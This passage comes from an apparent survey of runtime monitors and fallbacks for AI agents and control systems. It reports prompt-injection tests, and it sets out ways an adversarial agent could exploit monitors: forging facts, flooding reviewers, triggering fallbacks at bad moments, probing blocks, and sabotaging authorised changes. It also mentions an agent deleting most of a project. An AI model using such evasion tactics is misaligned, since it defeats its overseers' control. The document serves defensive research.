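Baheri and Wei first checked the method on a grid of 49 squares, where they could calculate the true risk. The nine central squares were unsafe, and moves sometimes slipped. The monitor certified a risk of at most 7.2%, while the true worst case was 0.9%. An adversary that always chose the worst permitted move reached an unsafe square in 1.0% of 40,000 episodes. They repeated the test with 100 fresh sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk stayed below the certified figure every time. But the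 monitor forbade about half of the possible moves. It would have forbidden about a quarter if it could have used all the data. The method discards some observations because the proof requires the number used for each combination to be fixed before anyone looks at the logs.

The second environment was a simulated file system. The monitor tracked whether the agent was in a protected directory, could write files, had confirmation for its change and had issued a destructive command. The agent's job was to get confirmation and then change a file in the production system. The agent could cause harm by giving itself access to production before getting confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending a message.

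The logs came from 4,000 runs by a competent agent that never took either harmful route. For comparison, Baheri and Wei built a monitor that treated the frequencies in the logs as exact, so it gave the harmful routes a probability of zero, certified zero risk and forbade nothing. An adversary then caused harm in all 200 repetitions. Their own monitor forbade 4.2% of the 96 combinations of position and call, or about four. With their own monitor in place, the adversary caused no harm and the competent agent still finished its task 99% of the time. A simpler rule that forbade any combination seen fewer than ten times was also safe, but it forbade 80.2% of combinations.

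Finally, they tested the same monitor, without rebuilding it, on real language models. The seven controllers were three sizes of Qwen2.5, each at two randomness settings, and the scripted agent that had produced the logs. In 39 of each controller's 150 episodes, the first file it read could contain a planted instruction to delete the production logs and send them out. Without the monitor, the share of episodes ending in harm ranged from zero to 84.7% across controllers. None of the 1,050 episodes run with the monitor ended in harm.

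The largest model, run without random sampling, followed the planted instruction in 31 of 39 attacked episodes when no monitor was present. The monitor blocked the deletions and left the model's success rate unchanged at 55.3%. The monitor raised the middle-sized model's success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%. That model tended to take write access before getting confirmation, and it went back for the confirmation when the monitor blocked that step. The smallest model, run without random sampling, always began with the forbidden step and never finished the task.

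These models have 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and are far weaker than current agents. They had only six tools to choose from and no shell. The 1,050 episodes are therefore modest evidence about capable agents, and the case for the monitor depends mostly on the proof.

### Whether the bound covers an adversary

The proof covers an adversarial agent. Like the bound Wan and colleagues derived, it has no term for the component that proposes actions, so an operator could replace a small model with a much more capable one without recalculating anything.

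A more capable adversary would instead look for places where the table doesn't match the environment. The file system's facts include whether the agent has confirmation, but not what it writes. A hostile agent could get confirmation for a harmless change and then write a harmful one. The bound would still be correct, because it doesn't cover sabotage of an authorised change.

The agent might also exploit a fact that the engineer left out. Baheri and Wei looked for such gaps by testing whether the previous position helped predict the next one once the current position was known. When they deliberately removed the fact about confirmation, the test flagged four of the seven combinations it could check. But the test can check only the histories in the logs, which came from a cooperative agent, and an adversary could create different ones.

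If the history can change the outcome probabilities by at most η, measured as the sum of the absolute differences, the bound rises by up to Tη/2 over T calls. For a ten-call task, an η of 0.01 would add up to five percentage points, which is the whole risk limit in the file-system test. Baheri and Wei describe η as a tolerance that the engineer declares, since the engineer can't determine it from the logs.

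The facts also have to be true. If the agent could forge a confirmation, the monitor would look up the wrong row of its table. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which concerns mobile phone networks, finds that earlier versions of the runtime assurance guarantee assume the errors in the monitor's estimates are either zero or random. When an adversary corrupts the monitor's inputs, the guarantee can fail abruptly instead of becoming slightly less reliable. Trusted software therefore has to record the facts without relying on the agent's account of them.

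*ProbGuard* (2025) also reduces an agent's situation to symbols and learns transition probabilities, but it gives much weaker protection because its probabilities describe how the agent behaves. It can intervene when the agent's usual behaviour is likely to lead to a violation, but an adversarial agent could change its behaviour after the operator had collected the data. Baheri and Wei avoid this problem by learning only how the environment responds and assuming the worst about the agent.

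### A safety value learned from outcomes

Few jobs fit into a table of 96 entries. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, instead train a small language model to read a description of the situation and estimate whether the agent can still avoid failure. The designer supplies a margin, a number that turns negative when the system fails. For a car it could be the distance to the nearest obstacle, and for a shopping agent the user's budget minus the total in the cart. The safety value of a situation is

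V = max over recovery policies of the smallest future margin.

If V is negative, the agent will fail whatever it does next. Suppose a cart contains $80 of goods, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove five items before checkout. The five most expensive items cost $8, $7, $6, $6 and $5, so removing them would bring the total down to $48. If the agent first removes a $2 item, the lowest total it can then reach is $51. That first removal makes failure certain, but a monitor that judged each step separately would probably allow it because it lowers the bill.

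Pandya and colleagues estimate the value by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error in a simulator. The same training produces a recovery policy that takes over when the monitor rejects an action. They call the combination ReGuard. Their main test was a simple driving simulation in which a car moved at constant speed past two round obstacles. At each step, the controller received a written description of the scene and chose to steer left, right or straight ahead.

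Driving on its own, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version that received the car's exact position and direction instead of a written description succeeded in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%. The written description therefore explains only part of ReGuard's failures. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, succeeded in 39.5%.

A Simplex monitor's most important job is to detect actions from which the system can't recover, and this was where ReGuard did worst. It detected only 56% of the actions that would leave the car in a position from which ReGuard's own recovery policy would fail, and classed the other 44% as safe. In Simplex terms, its recoverable set included many states that weren't recoverable. It rarely made the opposite error, correctly identifying 99% of the actions from which it could recover.

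The experiments do show why a monitor has to predict more than one step ahead. Pandya and colleagues trained another monitor to predict only whether the next action would cause a collision. They paired it with a recovery policy that succeeded in 81.9% of runs when it drove for the entire run. The pair did little better than the unprotected agent, because by the time the monitor detected a problem, it was often too late to recover. ReGuard did better because its monitor and recovery policy were trained together, so it tended to intervene while recovery was still possible.

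The shopping test used only eight carts, so one different result would change the success rate by 12.5 percentage points. ReGuard kept seven carts within a $50 budget, compared with five for the untrained version of the same model and seven for GPT-4o, which had no special training.

In a third test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model, instead of steering. Its warnings cut the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, the rate fell less, from 67.8% to 57.1%, so the reliability of a fallback that works through a person depends on how that person responds. Pandya and colleagues had given ReGuard the correct manoeuvre, so the test mainly measured whether ReGuard could persuade the driver to follow that manoeuvre.

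Pandya and colleagues state that they offer no formal guarantee. An exact safety value would hold against an adversarial agent, as the car's switching condition does. The learned value is only an estimate, so an adversary could look for actions among the 44% that ReGuard wrongly approves. Those errors may also be most common where they do the most damage. Nakamura, Bishop, Man and colleagues found in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) that a value learned only from a safety policy's own behaviour can be inaccurate for the actions that the main controller proposes. A hostile controller might propose actions even less like the safety policy's.

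Training also needs a simulator that gives reliable outcomes. A simulated shop can add up a cart, but a company would struggle to simulate every possible consequence of a change to its shared code. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many agent tasks have no such simulator.

### Reachability inside a language model

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies reachability to the text a model is producing, before any tool acts on it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each of its layers represents the latest token as a long list of numbers. Karnik and Bansal treat the list from the twentieth layer as the state of a dynamical system and each new token as one time step.

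Karnik and Bansal want to find the states from which a language model will go on to write something harmful. In control engineering, the set of states that lead to failure within a given time is called a backward reachable tube. To estimate this set, they train a small network to predict the lowest safety score that the text will reach before it ends. If the prediction is zero or less, a monitor raises an alarm. It can then stop the model or adjust the model's internal activations to raise the predicted score.

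The safety score comes from a classifier of offensive language trained on about 58 million tweets. With the language model Llama2-7b, the monitor detected 98.5% of the completions that ended up offensive but also flagged a quarter of the harmless ones. If one completion in ten were offensive, about 70% of its alarms would be false. A variant of the monitor trained only on the final score of each completion detected 96.0% of the offensive completions and flagged 16% of the harmless ones.

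The main advantage is early warning. Across five language models, the monitor raised its first alarm between the seventh and twelfth tokens on average, typically seven to ten tokens before the harmful text. Among prompts that would otherwise have led to offensive text, nudging made between 54% and 85% of the completions inoffensive, depending on the model. Some of the altered text didn't make sense, such as a completion that asked readers to imagine themselves in the shoes of a snowstorm.

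The same tweet classifier defined failure, supplied the training scores and evaluated the final results, so the experiment shows only that the method can steer text away from what the classifier labels offensive. Even an exact calculation of the reachable tube would prove no more than this. A polite email containing a stolen password would be outside the failure set, so the monitor would not be designed to prevent it. Karnik and Bansal say that any classifier could replace theirs, but even with a better one, the guarantee would cover only the harms that classifier detected.

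Robotics researchers face the same difficulty when a robot relies on cameras. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes safety filters that learn the failure set from labelled images and calculate reachability in a learned model of the world. According to *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), such filters assume that the robot's internal representation contains the features that matter for safety. If a camera image does not show that a pan is hot, for example, no calculation based on that image could keep the robot away from hot pans. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), Tabbara, Yang and Sibai tested whether general vision-language models could recognise failures from images and a written rule. The most accurate of the 11 models identified 95.2% of the safe scenes but only 56.4% of the failures.

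Karnik and Bansal's method offers no bound against an adversarial language model. Their network learns how one particular model continues its text when nothing disturbs the model and it always picks the most likely token. They had to train a separate network for each of the five models, whereas Baheri and Wei could replace the model freely. The monitor's evidence also comes from inside the untrusted component, and one layer's activations for the latest token don't capture everything that will affect the rest of the text. Karnik and Bansal leave tests against adaptive adversaries to future work.

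### Robots steered by language models

A language model that steers a robot is much easier to protect against, because the danger lies in the robot's movement. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) let GPT-4o drive two small wheeled robots, one in simulation and one in a laboratory. The model received the robot's position and the target, plus laser scanner readings in the simulation, and replied with a plan of three to five movements.

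The monitor calculates every position the robot could reach under the plan, allowing for noise and for errors in its model of the robot, and never has to interpret the language model's reasoning. Hafez and colleagues built the robot model from 600 steps of recorded driving, without writing down the robot's equations. If the reachable positions overlap an obstacle, the monitor adjusts the movements until they don't. If it can't find a safe adjustment in time, the robot continues with its previous safe plan, which ends in a stop.

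The proof uses the same induction as Black-Box Simplex and starts from a robot at rest in a safe place. Hafez and colleagues assume that obstacles don't move, that the robot senses them all instantly, that the noise has a known limit, and that the recorded data are enough to bound the model's errors. No robot collided in their tests. The check took 0.04 to 0.22 seconds, depending on the number of obstacles and the length of the plan, while GPT-4o could produce at most about 1.5 plans a second.

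This guarantee would hold against a hostile language model, provided that the model could move the robot only through the monitor. To save computation, the monitor checks a plan only when an obstacle is within a chosen distance. The designer has to base that distance on the fastest approach the motors allow, rather than on how GPT-4o usually drives.

The guarantee is harder to keep when the rules are in ordinary language. Tabbara and colleagues trained a single robot-arm filter to follow instructions such as avoiding the milk box. Without the filter, the arm hit a forbidden object in 76% of episodes when moving a block and in 84% when wiping a table. Using camera images, the filter reduced these rates to 46% and 72%. When it had the exact positions of all the objects, the rates were still 46% and 48%, so poor vision explains only some of the collisions. The learned safety value was unreliable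 even with complete information, and Tabbara and colleagues claim no guarantee.

Physical reachability also covers only physical failures. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands that made it skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or run short of fuel. A Simplex monitor that checked only collisions and road position detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. Tsai and Hariri then added checkpoints, restricted areas and remaining fuel to the monitor's state. The new monitor predicted several steps ahead and rejected commands that would make the mission impossible to complete, which raised the success rate to 73%.

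Those additions were possible because a computer can count checkpoints and measure fuel. The result is still a test score, not a bound on what a hostile planner could do, because the researchers chose the faults and the monitor predicted only a limited number of steps ahead. A hostile planner could choose commands that looked acceptable over those steps but left the car unable to finish. To rule this out, each prediction would have to end in a state from which the fallback was certain to complete the mission, but in all 30 of the new monitor's failed runs, the fallback took over and still could not save the mission.

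## The fallback: braking, halting, weaker models and people

After a monitor rejects an action, the system must do something safe instead. In Simplex, the fallback that takes over must work from every state the monitor allows, act before the harm happens, and need no help from the untrusted component. The car's brakes meet all three requirements, because the monitor switches to them while there is still room to stop and they work even if the driver keeps his foot on the accelerator.

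An agent's operator has more fallbacks to choose from, but none of them meets all three requirements for every job.

| Fallback | From every state the monitor allows? | In time? | Without the untrusted model's help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one action | Only if it is safe to leave the action out | Yes | Yes |
| Halt the agent | Only if it is safe to leave the work unfinished | Only if the halt reaches everything the agent has started | Yes, if separate software enforces it |
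| Ask the agent to try again | No, because it may never propose anything acceptable | Not reliably | No |
| Use a weaker model | Only if it understands the work it takes over | Usually | Only if it doesn't rely on the agent's notes or code |
| Ask a person | Only if the system can wait safely | Often not | Only if the person has other sources of information |
| Undo the action | Only if a usable copy of the earlier state exists | Not once an outsider has seen or used the result | Yes, if the agent can't alter the copy |

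If the fallback is to ask a person, the system also needs a second fallback that keeps it safe until the person answers. In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, a maintenance agent has a supervisor that responds to a failed check by sending the vehicle no command, writing a short explanation and calling a person. If a battery is likely to overheat, doing nothing isn't safe, so the supervisor reduces the vehicle's power, which it can reverse later.

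A weaker model has a harder job than the car's brakes because it has to finish the task, not just stop it. If an agent has rewritten half of the billing software in a way the weaker model can't follow, the weaker model may make the software worse. The company could have it start again from the last approved version, but would lose the agent's work since then. Training a model specifically for recovery doesn't guarantee success either. The recovery policy that Pandya and colleagues trained failed in nearly a fifth of its simulated drives.

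### When halting is safe

If an agent halts before sending a payment, the payment may be late, but somebody can send it the next day. If the agent halts halfway through moving customer records to a new database, the company's other programs may go on to use the incomplete database. Halting a car's controller is worse still, because a car moving at 20 m/s covers 25 m in 1.25 seconds if nobody is braking.

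The EU's AI Act requires a stop procedure that brings a system to "a halt in a safe state". *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that whether an agent has reached a safe state depends on which part of the system the operator stopped and what they preserved. Stopping the model doesn't cancel actions already waiting in other software or reverse completed ones.

*Stop Means Stop* (2026) examines five frameworks for building agents and finds that their controls for rejecting or stopping an action guarantee less than operators are likely to assume. The tests didn't involve a language model, so the gap is in the frameworks themselves. Another approach is to tell the agent to stop. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a test in which an agent is checking a server's health when a halt notice appears in the output of one of its commands. Such a halt needs the agent's cooperation,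 so it would fail the third requirement even if every agent tested so far had obeyed it.

Operators can sometimes redesign a job so that halting is safe. For example, they could divide the database move into small steps and allow each step only if trusted software could complete or reverse it. This rule corresponds to the car's switching condition.

### Undoing what an agent has done

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: somebody recorded that state in full, whoever is undoing the action can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

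Their experiments show that an undo command can meet these conditions and still do damage. In one, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the other writer's work. A method that merged the changes kept that work, but left the file unchanged when both edits affected the same line. The undo procedure for Git, a version-control program, worked after an ordinary commit, but when the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, it lost Git's record of the merge.

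Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 that change anything, they labelled 115 irreversible. These labels are drafts. When Sufi re-rated 148 of the tools with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched, and in most of the other cases Sufi put the tool in a less reversible class.

Reports of real accidents suggest that recovery often fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks caused some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to reverse. People are more likely to report serious accidents, so these figures probably overstate how often ordinary mistakes are permanent.

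Undoing an agent's work is difficult partly because one task can change several systems. An agent might edit files, add rows to a database and call a web service. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) notes that each system has its own way of keeping old versions, if it keeps any. The operator may have to restore a snapshot in one system and take a compensating action, such as a refund, in another. If several agents share a system, undoing one agent's work must not undo the others'. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an undo log that covers only changes made through the agent's own file tools, so the agent's developers added a separate snapshot of the project at each step that changes files.

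Even a language model's own state can survive a rollback, because servers store some of its intermediate calculations to save time. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), calculations left over from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request.

Rollback remains rare in research on long-running agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found some form of it in 27 of 435 works, and fewer could undo an effect outside the agent's own system. Newer designs such as *AgentRewind* (2026) restore the agent's context and environment together but keep a memory of what went wrong. However, *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), which describes a similar method, acknowledges that restoring a checkpoint can't retract an email. Restoring one can even add to the harm, because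 the restored agent may repeat an external action it has already taken (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, *ACRFence*, 2026).

### Holding actions back

Staged execution avoids much of this trouble by delaying the effects of an agent's actions. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes the agent's local changes in a separate copy and holds its outgoing messages in an outbox. When the agent finishes, the system checks the whole task, then either releases or discards everything. This works much like the edit automaton that held back the apples until the customer paid.

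The test set contained 45 tasks built to include a harmful step, such as putting a secret from a log file into a message. Without protection, the agent completed the harmful step in all 45. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. In a separate test, Cordon rolled back a failed step in about 4 milliseconds, and work could continue in all 15 trials. Restoring the files with Git left a median of 73 differences, and work could not continue in any trial. On two sets of ordinary tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

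The perfect score shows that the design works on the risks its developers had in mind. It doesn't establish a limit on the harm an adversary could do, because the final check still has to detect that harm. Cordon also covers only tools whose effects it can observe.

Zhong and colleagues apply the same idea to files. Their file system, YoloFS, keeps every change in a staging area until the user accepts it, and the agent can't accept its own changes. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 11 tasks in which a routine-looking command secretly damaged files. After seeing a list of the changes, the agent reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the job, as when a script deleted the source code after copying it elsewhere. The user could still reject the changes in those three tasks.

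The eight successes provide little assurance against an adversarial agent, because it could choose not to reverse anything. The remaining protection is the staging area and the user's review of it.

Staging can't help once the agent has read a secret, because nobody can reliably remove it from the agent's context or take it back from anyone the agent has told. YoloFS therefore asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files. The only fallback that works for disclosures is to refuse them in advance.

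### The cost in usefulness

A fallback that takes over too often can make the system less safe, because people stop using it. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". In a 1995 study of what pilots would count as interference, pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery should begin with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

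For agents, the interference is mostly requests for approval. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless runs and found that a person would have had to approve 1,904 actions. Only 119 of the agent's 770 successful runs would have needed no approval. In the Cordon tests, waiting for approval raised the average task time from about 26 seconds to 31, and a busy reviewer could take far longer.

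Better-designed requests can reduce this burden. YoloFS asks the user about the file an agent is trying to access rather than the command it is trying to run, and lets the agent change project files freely in the staging area. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and succeeded about equally often.

Refusals don't always make an agent less useful. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, a July 2026 study, simple checks raised the success rate of an agent working at a simulated airline's customer service desk. The airline's tools carried out any correctly written request, including those its policy forbade, so 78% of the agent's failures left the database wrong without producing an error message.

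The researchers added four gates that each checked proposed changes against the database. One blocked cancellations that the fare rules didn't allow. The other three checked baggage changes, blocked changes to the number of passengers, and required the agent to read a record before altering it. When a gate blocked a change, the agent received the reason and could try something else. The main test used GPT-4o mini on 50 tasks, with five attempts at each.

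| Measure | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|
| All 250 attempts | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Repeat test, 750 attempts | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| 26 tasks in which a gate intervened | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| 24 tasks in which no gate intervened | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| Tasks completed on all five attempts | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2, 250 attempts | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The improvement came mainly from tasks in which a gate intervened, which is good evidence that the gates caused it. The difference on the other 24 tasks could be chance. The GPT-5.2 result is weaker evidence because the researchers didn't repeat it, and both models are now old. Some of the benefit may also have come from the explanations, which gave the agent extra information.

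The cancellation gate intervened 161 times and was right every time, while the baggage gate was right in only 2 of 42 interventions. In one task, the customer lied to get a forbidden cancellation. The agent handled this correctly in all 16 attempts with the gates, compared with at most one in 16 without them. The difference arose because the cancellation gate relied on the database rather than the customer's story.

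The gates guarantee that a forbidden change is blocked, but not that the agent can finish the rest of the job. In one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts. Gates also didn't help in a simulated shop whose tools already enforced the rules. If a gate crashed, the software let the change through. This keeps bugs from blocking honest work, but an adversarial agent could look for a request that crashes the gate. A Simplex design would respond to a crash by switching to the fallback.

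### Triggering the fallback on purpose

A hostile driver can make the car brake whenever he likes by accelerating towards the wall. He gains nothing by choosing the moment, because the fallback has to work from every state the monitor allows. This holds only if the failure set includes every harm that braking might cause, such as a lorry hitting the car from behind. Many fallbacks for agents work most of the time but not always, so an adversarial agent could trigger one at a moment when it would fail. For example, it could do something blatantly forbidden halfway through the database move so that the monitor halts it there.

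An agent could also use up its reviewers' time. Suppose an organisation's staff can review 50 actions a day, and its agent produces 999 harmless actions that look suspicious and one that is harmful. If the staff choose 50 at random, they have a 5% chance of seeing the harmful one. If the organisation blocks the actions they don't review, the agent only delays work. If it lets those actions through, the harmful one will probably succeed.

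The flood of requests may also wear the reviewers down. Zhong and colleagues found that in 80 of their 290 reports, users had set the agent to run without asking for approval. One user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Nothing suggests that this agent was adversarial, but an adversarial one could deliberately cause the same frustration.

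Finally, the agent could force the weaker model into use. If the weaker model is bad at repairing billing software, an agent trying to make that software fail could get itself replaced just before a difficult repair.

Operators can limit the number of requests and alarms an agent generates. YoloFS lets a user refuse access to a file and block further requests for it, though the agent could still ask about thousands of other files. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* recommends limiting how fast an agent acts and its total budget, which also limits how many alarms it can cause.

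The strongest response is to suspend an agent that causes too many alarms, much as some runtime assurance systems wait for a person to reset them. Suppose each harmless action has a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, and the organisation suspends an agent at its sixth alarm in a 200-action task. If the false alarms are independent, an honest agent would be suspended in about 1.6% of tasks. An adversarial agent could avoid suspension by stopping at five alarms per task. Over 500 tasks a day, it would cause 2,500 alarms, compared with about 1,000 from honest agents. The organisation therefore also needs a limit on total alarms across all copies of the model.

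Suspension works best against an agent that is trying to stay in use, since every alarm it deliberately triggers gives the operator evidence against it. But it would also serve an agent that is trying to stop the work. The organisation can withstand such a suspension only if its staff and the weaker model can do the essential work until it ends.

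## When the untrusted component adapts to its monitor

A monitor's decisions can change the behaviour of the component it watches. During a task, an agent whose action is blocked usually proposes another, which may be safer or more dangerous. During training, developers reward a model for getting work done, so a monitor that blocks actions also affects which behaviour earns a reward.

The hostile driver would gain nothing from either, because the switching condition already accounts for every command he can send. An operator who relies on a measured miss rate lacks this protection.

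### Blocking changes the next proposal

A company can test a monitor cheaply by running it on recordings of its agent's past work and counting the actions it would have blocked. Ray proves that these recordings, even when combined with the monitor's known error rates, may not show how the system will behave once the monitor starts blocking actions.

The proof uses two systems, which we can treat as agents that each make two proposals. Suppose each agent's first proposal is harmful 10% of the time, and the monitor gives every proposal the same score, so the scores don't distinguish harmful proposals from harmless ones. Agent A's second proposal is always harmless. Agent B's is always harmless if the monitor allowed its first proposal, but harmful half of the time if the monitor blocked it.

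Without blocking, the two agents produce the same recordings, with harm in 10% of runs. If the monitor blocks the first proposal in each run and allows the second, agent A never causes harm, but agent B causes it in 50% of runs, five times as often as with no monitor. To make agent B safe, the monitor would have to block both proposals, which would raise the average number of harmless proposals blocked per run from 0.9 to 1.4. Collecting more recordings without blocking wouldn't help distinguish the agents.

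The best response to a suspicious action therefore depends on what a block would lead to. Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, λ the weight the company gives to harm, and w the cost of blocking a harmless action. Ray shows that the best monitor blocks when

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ,

where Γ is the expected cost of all later steps after a block, minus their expected cost if the monitor allows the action. If λ is 100, w is 1 and p is 2%, the left side is 1.02. The monitor should block if blocking has no later effect, but should allow the action if a block would add 2 to later costs.

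To use this rule, the company needs a model of how the agent responds to blocks. In a fully specified two-step example with a 5% limit on harm, Ray calculated a cost of 0.55 for the best monitor that remembered the whole run, 0.86 for the best monitor that used only the current score and step, and 1.14 for the best fixed threshold. But an adversarial agent could exploit the rule by reacting badly to every block, which would raise Γ and make the monitor more lenient.

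### Rerunning tasks with the monitor on

Ray also tested how blocking affects a small language model agent, using tasks and attacks from AgentDojo. Ray ran the agent 949 times without a gate, 949 times with a strict gate, and 949 times with a lenient one.

| Measure | No gate | Strict gate | Lenient gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of calls blocked | None | 78% | 12% |
| Successful attacks | 45 (4.7%) | 4 (0.4%) | 30 (3.2%) |
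| User's task completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The strict gate clearly reduced attacks, though it blocked most of what the agent tried to do. The lenient gate's improvement could be chance.

In a separate test, Ray compared the same 389 tasks with and without each gate. Thirty-four attacks succeeded only without the strict gate, and five succeeded only with it. For the lenient gate, the counts were 29 and 22. A test on recordings could have identified attacks that the lenient gate would stop, but none of the 22 that succeeded only with it, so it would have made the gate look much better than it was.

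Ray takes the new attacks as proof that blocking changed the agent's later behaviour. Some of them could be due to chance if the agent's choices vary between runs. A second set of runs without a gate would show how many new attacks to expect from chance alone.

The agent in these tests wasn't trying to defeat the gate. An agent that was trying could use each block to learn what the monitor detects. Explaining a refusal makes this easier, although explanations may have helped the airline's customer service agent finish more tasks. Ray recommends that anyone evaluating a gate should report whether the agent can see that an action has been blocked, and should run the same tasks with and without the gate.

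### Retraining a controller after an intervention

Engineers can use a monitor's interventions to improve an unreliable controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, add retraining to a Simplex design with a neural controller:

1. The neural controller proposes a command that would make the plant's next state unrecoverable, so the fallback takes over.
2. While the fallback runs the plant, the neural controller continues to propose commands, but they have no effect.
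3. A simulation shows where each proposed command would have led. The training software gives unrecoverable commands a large penalty and rewards the others according to performance.
4. The monitor returns control once another switch looks unlikely in the near future.

In one version of the last step, the monitor simulates the retrained controller for several time steps and checks that it wouldn't trigger the fallback. In a simpler version, the monitor waits until the plant is far enough from the switching boundary. As in other Simplex designs, the choice between them doesn't affect safety.

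Phan and colleagues tested the design on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and controlled the rover for 70,974 time steps, each of which produced one update to the neural controller. They then tested successive versions of the controller without the fallback, from the same 1,000 starting points. Between the original and final versions, the number of runs in which the controller proposed an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. These about 71,000 updates, which concentrated on situations the rover met, improved the controller more than three million further steps of ordinary training did.

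In another simulation, the neural controller chose insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fallback could only turn off the pump, because nothing in the system could counteract an excessive dose. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the controller, and it triggered the fallback in 250 of its first 400 runs. It didn't trigger the fallback in any of the next 9,600 runs.

The results depended on which commands the controller learned from. In a separate experiment with an inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues replaced each unrecoverable command with one from the fallback and trained the controller on the replacement. In later tests, the controller proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, typically about 15 steps into a 500-step run. It had learned only from the replacements, so it had no examples of what made its own commands dangerous. When they instead penalised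 the controller's own unrecoverable commands, it proposed none in 1,000 runs.

### Whether a controller comes to depend on its filter

A controller trained behind a safety filter might behave well only while the filter is active. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) looked for this by training 880 controllers and testing each 100 times with a filter and 100 times without. They used two learning algorithms, four kinds of filter and several training methods, and repeated each combination with ten random seeds. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions.

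To dock, the spacecraft had to come within 20 metres of another at no more than 0.2 m/s, and its speed limit fell as it approached. The filter enforced the speed limits. These are the results in two dimensions for one of the algorithms, PPO, with a Simplex filter whose protected set the engineers had defined in advance:

| Training method | Success with filter | Success without filter | Steps per run that broke a speed limit, without filter |
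|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 |
| No filter, penalty for breaking limits | 67% | 68% | 1.1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Filter, learning from corrected commands | 0% | 0% | 18 |

The controllers trained with a filter but no penalty learned to dock while relying on the filter to enforce the speed limits. Their success rate alone doesn't reveal this dependence, because they docked almost as often without the filter. But without it, they broke a speed limit in about two thirds of their steps. When the filter was on, it had to intervene in a similar share of steps.

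The penalty affected safe behaviour much more than the filter did. Learning from corrected commands failed completely here, much as it had on Phan and colleagues' pendulum. It did work on Hamilton and colleagues' own pendulum with their other learning algorithm, SAC.

A penalty didn't always prevent dependence. With a filter that simulated the fallback instead of using a set defined in advance, removing the filter cut docking success in two dimensions from 92% to 34% for controllers trained without a penalty, and from 73% to 46% for those trained with one. In three dimensions, the penalised controllers did about equally well with the filter (89%) and without it (92%). Hamilton and colleagues conclude that controllers "sometimes" become dependent, and whether they do can vary with the random seed.

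A controller's dependence on its filter is acceptable if the filter will always be running. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), simulated controllers chose both their commands and how long to wait before sending the next one. Removing the filter and its penalty cut the time between commands by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84 across three systems. The study describes the filter as a safety floor that a learned controller can use.

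A controller that depends on its filter gives no second layer of protection. If the filter fails, the controllers trained without a penalty will break the speed limits almost immediately. Developers who rely on both alignment training and control have a similar problem if the model has learned to behave well only where a monitor would stop it from behaving badly. A test with the monitor on wouldn't reveal this.

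### Training against a monitor that makes mistakes

Neural Simplex can penalise every unrecoverable command because its monitor calculates which ones are unrecoverable. If the monitor is a fallible judge, training can penalise only the harm that the judge detects.

The billing monitor misses 1% of harmful changes to code it understands and 41% of harmful changes to code it doesn't, for an average of 5% on the test set. Suppose the agent submits 10,000 changes during training, and 1,000 of them are harmful, in the same mix as the test set. The monitor blocks 950 of the harmful changes and allows the other 50. For simplicity, assume it allows all 9,000 harmless ones. Training then shifts the agent's submissions to match the mix of changes that passed.

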